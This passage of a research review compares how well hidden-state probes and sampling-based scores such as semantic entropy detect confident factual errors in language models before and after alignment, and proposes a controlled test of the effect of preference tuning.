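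Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for a wrong answer that changes with the random seed, while Kim and colleagues use it for answers that are always wrong, whether or not they change. So none of Kim and colleagues' categories is equivalent to a confident error as defined by repeated sampling, where the model gives the same wrong answer each time. If a model asked for the capital of Australia says "Sydney" in ten samples, they would class the error as a semantic illusion if a paraphrase makes the model say "Canberra", and as a confabulation if the model stays wrong and unhedged under every variation.

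The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on TriviaQA and SimpleQA. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 62% of errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. When they added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations fell to 4% of errors and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. So for most errors that rewording could not fix, the model would say it didn't know at least once if invited to.

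The table gives the share of each type missed by seven detectors based on uncertainty.

| Type of error | Answer-only instructions | With the "I don't know" instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 35.6% | 35.9% |
| Confabulation | 34.2% | 50.4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 22.9% | 30.8% |

Errors that a model still asserts after being invited to abstain are the hardest to detect. The 50.4% figure is rough because the detectors differed widely (standard deviation of 33.5 points) and few errors remained in that group.

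Kim and colleagues treat it as a flaw when a detector often flags errors labeled as expressed uncertainty, since they don't count these as hallucinations. But an error gets this label if the model hedges even once under any variation, and the detectors are given only the original question. Nearly all of these errors appeared without hedging under the answer-only instructions, so a user would probably have received a plain wrong answer, and a detector would have been right to flag it.

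Among uncertainty-based detectors, those that use internal states caught the largest share of confabulations, and they caught a larger share of confabulations than of semantic illusions. This supports using hidden states to detect errors when the output shows no sign of a mistake. The evidence is limited because this group contains only four methods, two of which also use other signals. The detection rates also don't account for false alarms on correct answers.

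### Why probes succeed in some tests and fail in others

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they test different errors against different correct answers.

| Source | Wrong answers | Correct answers | Probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | Repeated in every sample, financial questions | Repeated in every sample | 0.68–0.77 |
| Tan and colleagues | Repeated in every sample, science and trivia | Samples may differ | 0.75–0.86 |
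| Cheang and colleagues | Associated, facts about people | Samples may differ | 0.63–0.69 |
| Cheang and colleagues | Unassociated, facts about people | Samples may differ | 0.92–0.93 |

The mix of errors alone can move a score a long way. If a share s of the wrong answers is associated, a single probe's overall AUROC is

s · (AUROC on associated errors) + (1 − s) · (AUROC on unassociated errors).

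With the scores for Llama-3-8B, s = 16% gives 0.89 and s = 75% gives 0.75. A single probe would probably do somewhat worse, because including associated errors in the training data lowered detection of unassociated errors from about 0.9 to 0.8. Neither Wang nor Tan and colleagues separated associated from unassociated errors, so the mix in their tests is unknown.

The task probably matters too. Many of Wang's confident errors are mistakes in a calculation, and a wrong formula may leave traces in the hidden states that don't show up in the output probabilities. When a model makes a false association about a famous person, it retrieves a fact in the usual way, but the fact answers a different question, so the error may leave no such trace.

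The probe may also do better when the model knows the correct answer. The probe tests in *HACK* cover only questions the model can answer, so the correct answer may still influence the hidden states while the model writes the wrong one. On PopQA, the confident errors are on questions the model never answered correctly in six attempts. Phillips and colleagues' trivia results, in which a probe often assigned a higher risk to wrong answers with zero entropy, probably include both kinds of question.

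Training data explains some of the differences. There is little reason to expect a probe for abstention to rank confident errors correctly, and in *HACK*, adding errors the model made with certainty to the training data improved the probe. The FinQA results fit this pattern. On unanimous answers, the probe scored best for Qwen3-8B, which had the largest share of unanimous errors, and worst for Llama-3.1-8B, which had the smallest, though three models are too few to establish a cause. Adding examples also helps only so much, since Cheang and colleagues trained probes directly on associated errors and reached only 0.63 to 0.69.

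For these errors, Cheang and colleagues recommend checking answers against an outside source. In Kim and colleagues' tests, methods that supply external knowledge corrected about 20% of the confabulations they detected, while the other methods corrected almost none. A second model can also help when it doesn't share the error. Among the three models that Sadeghi and Becker compared, 9% to 63% of one model's confident errors were on questions where another was also confidently wrong.

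## Comparing detectors on base and aligned checkpoints

Wang tested probes only on aligned checkpoints, while Cheang and colleagues used only base ones. Neither study can show whether preference tuning changed how well a detector works, because that requires comparing the same model before and after tuning. Several studies compare related checkpoints, but most cover only one kind of detector, and in some the "before" model had already had some post-training.

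### Why two studies of RLHF disagree

In *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) compared the base and RLHF versions of Llama 2. In the 70-billion-parameter model, RLHF lowered the entropy of the answers and the number of different meanings among them, but they concluded that the model's uncertainty still separated right from wrong answers about as well as before. The table gives their AUROCs for semantic entropy and for the negative log-likelihood of a single answer, −log p(answer).

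| Questions | Semantic entropy, base | Semantic entropy, RLHF | Log-likelihood, base | Log-likelihood, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| SciQA (science) | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| CoQA (conversations about a passage) | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
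| Average | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The average for semantic entropy barely changes because a fall of 0.11 on CoQA offsets gains elsewhere. Log-likelihood improves on all five sets. Answer length is a likely reason, because the score is a sum over tokens, so the base checkpoint's rambling answers score high whether or not they are right. On a separate set of questions that the models got wrong, the score averaged 25.3 for the base checkpoint and 11.2 after RLHF.

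Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) got a much less favorable result in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, where they compared Llama 3.1 70B with Nemotron, a variant with additional RLHF, on 200 SimpleQA questions. The AUROC fell from 0.591 on Llama to 0.498 on Nemotron, which is no better than chance.

The two studies used different scores. Matta and colleagues used a form of self-consistency called SliCK. They drew 16 answers at temperature 0.5, had a language model group them by meaning, and discarded refusals. Their confidence in a given answer was the share of the remaining samples that matched it, so every collapsed question gets a confidence of 1. If a model's samples agree about as often on wrong answers as on right ones, the AUROC is near 0.5.

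Tomani and colleagues calculated semantic entropy from the model's probabilities for whole answers:

SE ≈ −(1/K) Σ log p(Cⱼ),

where K is the number of groups and p(Cⱼ) is the probability of group j. As written, the formula doesn't rescale the probabilities to sum to one, so a collapsed question scores −log p(C), which need not be zero. Suppose a model gives Paris a probability of 0.999 and Sydney a probability of 0.95, and all the samples agree on both questions. SliCK is 1 for both. The formula gives 0.001 for Paris and 0.051 for Sydney, so it ranks the wrong answer as riskier.

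The reported averages fit this reading. On the questions that the RLHF version answered wrongly, semantic entropy averaged 6.96. An entropy based on each group's share of the samples could reach that value only with more than 1,000 groups, so much of the score must reflect how improbable each exact wording is. For example, a 20-token answer has −log p = 7.1 if each token has a probability of 0.7. Because the score includes this output-level signal, the result from Tomani and colleagues doesn't show that counting different meanings still works after RLHF.

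The result from Matta and colleagues is weak evidence of harm from RLHF for other reasons. Their "before" model has an AUROC of 0.591 and a calibration error of 0.365, the same figures their appendix gives for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The comparison thus appears to start from an aligned checkpoint and measure only the effect of more RLHF. The sample is also small. If the model answered about 40 of the 200 questions correctly, each AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.05, and a fall of 0.093 could be due to chance.

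RLHF also lowered the calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.365 to 0.325. A model's calibration can improve even as its confidence becomes useless for ranking answers. If its samples always agree, its confidence is always 1, so its AUROC is 0.5 and its calibration error equals its error rate. Any gain in accuracy then lowers the calibration error but leaves the AUROC at 0.5.

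Tomani and colleagues also compared the base and RLHF versions of Llama 2 7B with Vicuna, a version that other developers had fine-tuned on about 125,000 shared chatbot conversations. They tested the detection of unsafe answers rather than false ones. On one set of harmful prompts, log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.43 for the base checkpoint, 0.44 for Vicuna and 0.78 for the RLHF version. The RLHF version responded safely to 92% of these prompts, probably in most cases with a refusal in standard wording. An unsafe answer would then stand out as unusual text. False answers to factual questions don't differ in form from correct ones in this way, so the improvement may not carry over to them.

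### Truth directions before and after alignment

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether post-training changes how a model represents truth in its hidden states. They gave each model four labeled statements, two true and two false, followed by a new statement to label TRUE or FALSE. One false statement places Seattle in France. They stored the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answered.

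To choose the layer, they used causal tracing. They ran the model on a true statement and on a matching false one, copied a single hidden state from the first run into the second, and measured how far the verdict moved toward TRUE. At the chosen layer, they calculated a truth direction t by subtracting the mean hidden state of the false statements from that of the true ones. The probe is then

p = σ(h·t).

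For each of six sets of statements, the direction was found from the other five sets and tested on that one. The direction from the base checkpoint was also applied to the hidden states of two aligned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Statements about | Base probe on base | Fine-tuned: own probe | Fine-tuned: base probe | Instruct: own probe | Instruct: base probe |
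|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 94.7 | 95.9 |
| Spanish–English translation | 97.2 | 98.5 | 98.9 | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Inventors | 92.7 | 92.0 | 93.1 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| Animal classes | 97.2 | 96.0 | 95.6 | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0 | 94.9 | 97.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 |
| Mixed facts | 77.1 | 77.6 | 77.7 | 82.5 | 80.9 |
| Average | 89.5 | 90.6 | 91.3 | 92.7 | 93.2 |

The base probe works as well on the aligned versions as their own probes do. On statements about cities, it is more accurate on the Instruct version than on the base checkpoint it was trained on. Later training may have moved the hidden states of true and false statements further apart along the same direction. But the probe has no constant term, so an overall shift of the hidden states relative to its fixed cutoff could also have raised its accuracy. An AUROC would help distinguish these explanations.

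Du and colleagues also added the truth direction to the hidden states of false statements, or subtracted it from those of true ones, to reverse the model's true-or-false answer. They measured the change as a share of the largest possible change. For example, if P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) for false statements rises from −0.8 to 0.7, the effect is 1.5/1.8 = 0.83. On the Instruct version, the base version's direction had an effect of 0.66 to 0.90 across the six sets, within 0.04 of the effect of the Instruct version's own direction on every set.

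A direction found in the base checkpoint does not always work in the aligned one. Adding the Instruct version's own direction for refusing harmful requests made it refuse all of the harmless test prompts, but adding the base checkpoint's refusal direction made it refuse only 8%. Later training had changed the representation of refusal much more than that of truth.

Du and colleagues also copied hidden states between checkpoints. States from the base checkpoint nearly always worked in the aligned versions, but copying in the other direction often failed. They conclude that later training keeps the base checkpoint's representations of facts and adds new ones. A probe trained on the base checkpoint might therefore miss errors that depend on the added representations.

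They found no simple explanation for the aligned versions' greater confidence. Some neurons in the last layer, called entropy neurons, mainly change how concentrated the output probabilities are without changing which token is most likely, much as a temperature setting does. The base and aligned versions had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, so the change in confidence must have another cause.

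### Why labeling statements is an easier test

Statements about cities and chemical symbols are short, unambiguous and mostly familiar to a capable model. The prompt also requires a verdict, so the hidden state just before the verdict should contain the answer the model is about to give. The probe can succeed by detecting that answer.

A probe that detects the model's verdict can identify wrong answers only if that verdict is right. If a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will probably label that statement TRUE, and the probe will repeat the error. P(True) has the same weakness. A truth direction can therefore transfer almost perfectly between checkpoints and still fail to detect confident errors.

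Du and colleagues did not test probes on the models' own answers. Different developers also trained their fine-tuned and Instruct versions separately from the same base checkpoint, so the small differences between the two versions can't show what preference tuning adds to supervised fine-tuning. The results do show that alignment does not necessarily scramble the hidden states, which makes it plausible that a correctness probe would also keep working.

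### Probes and semantic entropy on the same models

In *Kernel Language Entropy*, Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) ran both kinds of detector on six base checkpoints from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families and on their aligned counterparts. They used five question sets for each model, giving 60 tests. Their correctness probe was a logistic regression on the last layer's hidden states. The table gives AUROCs for the two largest aligned models, with standard errors mostly around 0.03.

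| Questions | Llama 2 70B Chat: semantic entropy | Llama 2 70B Chat: probe | Falcon 40B Instruct: semantic entropy | Falcon 40B Instruct: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Natural Questions | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| SQuAD, without the passages | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

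Semantic entropy scores higher on all four factual sets, while the probe scores higher on arithmetic for both models. That fits Wang's finding that probes have their largest advantage on calculation errors. A probe on a middle layer might have done better. These scores again cover all questions, whether or not the samples agree.

The study's main purpose was to test a new sampling-based score, kernel language entropy, which allows two answers to be partly alike. The score is the entropy of the eigenvalues of a matrix of similarities between answers. If a model's samples split equally between two unrelated meanings, both eigenvalues are 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69, the same as semantic entropy. If the two meanings have a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues become 0.9 and 0.1 and the entropy falls to 0.33. When all the samples for a question are identical, the score is 0, so it can't rank such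 questions either.

Nikitin and colleagues compared methods by how often one beat another, separately for base and aligned checkpoints. Their new score had a clear advantage on aligned checkpoints but only a marginal one on base checkpoints, where scores based on token probabilities did relatively better. On aligned checkpoints, the version of semantic entropy that only counts samples beat the version that uses the model's probabilities. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning makes those probabilities less reliable.

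This can be consistent with the results from Tomani and colleagues, in which log-likelihood improved after RLHF, because a win rate only compares methods with one another on the same checkpoints. A method's score can rise from 0.61 to 0.80 after alignment, and the method can still win less often if its competitors improve more.

The probe's win rate on base checkpoints is also misleadingly low. For the base version of Llama 2 13B, the probe's training answers were all right or all wrong on four of the five question sets, so it could not learn to tell right answers from wrong ones. Nikitin and colleagues gave it a score of zero on those sets, so it automatically lost four of the 30 tests on base checkpoints.

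Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs*, also included base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and 13B, with the same type of probe as a baseline. Their score replaces the usual entropy with the Rényi entropy,

−log Σ p(C)²,

after adjusting the probability of each answer for how sensitive it is to small changes. The adjustment borrows its mathematics from quantum physics. Without the adjustment, the 6/3/1 split over Sydney, Canberra and Melbourne would score 0.78, and ten matching answers would score 0.

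The adjusted score beat the probe in most of their 116 experiments, but that count pools base and chat checkpoints, several other models and three levels of numerical precision. It therefore can't show whether alignment favors one type of detector, or by how much. Their two Mistral checkpoints aren't a matched pair either, because the base model is version 0.1 and the aligned model is version 0.3.

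Orgad and colleagues sorted errors by how consistently a model repeats them, and also probed pretrained and instruct versions of the same models. Their sorting method is useful here because it can separate confident errors from the rest at each checkpoint before anyone compares detectors.

### Fine-tuning an already aligned model

Further training does not always weaken sampling-based detectors. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared both types of detector before and after supervised fine-tuning on questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SQuAD. They call their starting models "Base", but all three are instruct models, so the study measures the effect of fine-tuning an aligned checkpoint on a narrow task.

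They used three efficient fine-tuning methods, LoRA, DoRA and PiSSA, which train small additional matrices and leave most of the model's weights fixed. They computed semantic entropy from ten answers sampled at temperature 1. For the probes, they trained logistic regressions on each version's own answers and reported results from the best layer. The table gives AUROCs before fine-tuning and their averages over the three methods afterwards.

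| Model and questions | Semantic entropy, before | Semantic entropy, after | Probe, before | Probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, Natural Questions | 0.701 | 0.747 | 0.753 | 0.724 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TriviaQA | 0.815 | 0.864 | 0.809 | 0.855 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SQuAD | 0.715 | 0.774 | 0.710 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Natural Questions | 0.767 | 0.776 | 0.760 | 0.743 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, TriviaQA | 0.832 | 0.870 | 0.856 | 0.866 |
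| Qwen2.5-3B, SQuAD | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.736 | 0.741 |
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | 0.705 | 0.770 | 0.775 | 0.726 |
| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 0.787 | 0.882 | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| Mistral-7B, SQuAD | 0.683 | 0.755 | 0.781 | 0.755 |

Before fine-tuning, the probe scored higher than semantic entropy in six of the nine pairs. Afterwards, semantic entropy scored higher in eight and tied with the probe in the ninth. Semantic entropy improved in all nine pairs, while the probe got worse on Natural Questions for all three models and changed little in several other cases. Updating all of a model's weights also raised semantic entropy's score in every pair, by 0.054 to 0.142, but Hu and colleagues did not train probes on those versions.

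Accuracy rose by only 0.1 to 6.1 percentage points with the efficient methods, too little to explain the gains easily. Hu and colleagues link the gains to more uniform answers. On Natural Questions, the average answer shrank from about 12 tokens to about 5, and length varied less across samples. If fine-tuning removes differences in wording or detail that had split correct answers into several groups, more correct answers will fall into a single group. That helps semantic entropy as long as wrong answers do not converge to the same extent.

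To check whether a shorter answer format was enough to produce the same effect as fine-tuning, they put examples of short answers in the original Llama model's prompt. On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, semantic entropy performed slightly worse, which suggests that the change in the weights mattered. But on SQuAD, the examples raised semantic entropy's AUROC from 0.715 to 0.767, nearly as much as fine-tuning did on average. Prompt format can therefore account for much of an apparent training effect on some tasks.

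These results suggest that a loss of variety in a model's answers isn't always harmful. Supervised fine-tuning on correct short answers rewards agreement on the right answer, but preference tuning can also reward a plausible error. The study can't test this difference because it added no preference tuning beyond what the starting models already had.

### What else changes between checkpoints

The mix of errors may differ between checkpoints, and this can change a probe's overall AUROC substantially. If alignment mainly corrects errors from missing knowledge, which are easier to detect, the AUROC falls even though the model has improved and the remaining errors are no harder to detect than before.

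Preference tuning also changes which questions the model answers correctly. An aligned checkpoint may correctly answer some difficult questions that the base checkpoint got wrong, and a probe that partly detects difficulty will rate those answers as risky. Comparing only questions with the same outcome at both checkpoints avoids this problem, but it leaves out the questions where tuning changed whether the answer was correct.

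Refusals can leave the base and aligned checkpoints with different test questions. Matta and colleagues discarded samples in which the model declined to answer. If alignment teaches a model to decline when it is unsure, the remaining questions are mostly ones it is confident about. A detector then has fewer easily detected errors to find, even though users receive fewer wrong answers.

Prompts are hard to equalize because base and aligned checkpoints are suited to different input. A base checkpoint can mishandle a chat format, and a plain list of questions may not bring out an aligned model's usual behavior. Du and colleagues gave every checkpoint the same examples, which makes the hidden states easier to compare. A test of how detectors perform in deployment should also include each checkpoint's usual format.

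Answer length affects the grouping of samples, the total log-likelihood and the grading. Tomani and colleagues marked an answer correct if it contained the reference answer. On 200 SciQA answers, this rule accepted 65% while human graders accepted 77%, so it marked many correct answers wrong. If one checkpoint writes longer answers or words them differently, its labels may contain more or fewer of these mistakes. This would change the measured AUROC even if the detector stayed the same.

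### A test that would isolate preference tuning

None of these studies scores both a probe and a sampling-based detector on collapsed questions at the base, fine-tuned and preference-tuned checkpoints of one model. Public checkpoints are enough for a first version of that test. OLMo 2 is a good candidate because its 7- and 13-billion-parameter models are available after pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and DPO. A pilot should first confirm that enough of these models' short answers collapse.

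A stronger version would include new training runs. The researchers would start from one fine-tuned checkpoint and run DPO on the same data with β set to 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. This should produce models that differ mainly in how much their sampled answers agree. The researchers would also train a control by supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone, for the same number of steps. The control would separate the effect of further training on those answers from the effect of comparing them with rejected ones.

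The questions should have short answers that a program can grade reliably, such as names and numbers. All checkpoints would receive the same prompt with a few solved examples, and a second run would use the aligned checkpoints' normal chat format. The researchers would draw 20 answers per question from each checkpoint at temperature 1. They would use the first ten to determine whether the question is collapsed and the other ten to compute semantic entropy. With separate samples, semantic entropy could detect disagreement that the first ten missed.

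The main comparison would use questions for which the preference-tuned checkpoint gives the same answer in all of the first ten samples, and that answer is also the most common one at the earlier checkpoints. The question, the answer and its correctness are then the same at every checkpoint, and only the model's weights, and therefore its hidden states and probabilities, differ. So differences in accuracy, length or the set of errors can't explain a change in the score.

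The most informative questions in this set are those on which the base checkpoint's samples disagreed. In the invented Sydney example, six of ten samples answered Sydney before alignment and all ten did afterwards. The researchers would compare such errors with correct answers that changed in the same way, for instance from six matching samples to ten. They would report separately the questions on which the base checkpoint's samples already agreed, since preference tuning did not cause that agreement.

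At each checkpoint, they would train a correctness probe on the hidden states for other questions selected by the same rule. They would also apply the base checkpoint's probe to the later checkpoints without retraining it, as Du and colleagues did with truth directions. The comparison needs several simpler detectors:

- average token log-probability and P(True);
- a classifier trained on the text of the question and answer;
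- a probe on a different model's hidden states;
- the base checkpoint's semantic entropy for the same question.

The last of these matters because the base checkpoint's samples may still show the disagreement that alignment removed. If those samples tended to split 9/1 on questions the aligned model answers correctly and 6/3/1 on questions it gets wrong, the base checkpoint's semantic entropy would separate the two groups without any labels. A developer with access to both checkpoints could then check the aligned model's answers by sampling the base model, and a probe would be worth training only if it detected errors better than this method.

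With 1,000 errors and 1,000 correct answers in the main group, an AUROC of 0.70 would have a 95% interval of about ±0.02. The interval for the difference between two checkpoints would be about ±0.03 or less, because both answer the same questions. If 5% of questions produced an error of the required kind, collecting 1,000 errors would take about 20,000 questions. The researchers should decide in advance how large a fall in AUROC counts as a real loss, for example 0.05.

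| Result on newly collapsed questions | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The retrained probe beats the simpler detectors and loses less than 0.05 between the base and preference-tuned checkpoints | Preference tuning removed the disagreement but left a usable signal in the hidden states |
| The base checkpoint's probe fails after preference tuning, but a retrained probe works | The signal remains in a different form, so developers must retrain the probe after each stage |
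| The probe works until DPO and then falls to the level of the simpler detectors, while the control keeps its score | Preference tuning weakened the signal, or at least made it inaccessible to a linear probe |
| The probe never beats the simpler detectors at any checkpoint | The probe was mainly detecting wording or difficulty, and there was no additional signal to preserve |

The runs with different values of β would provide a further check. Lower values should make more questions collapse, so the researchers would compare the runs only on the questions that collapse in all of them. If the probe's score on those questions stays level while the answers' probabilities move closer to 1, the signal does not depend on the model's remaining uncertainty. A steady fall in the score as β decreases would suggest that the probe had been detecting that uncertainty, and that stronger preference tuning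 would eventually make the probe fail too.
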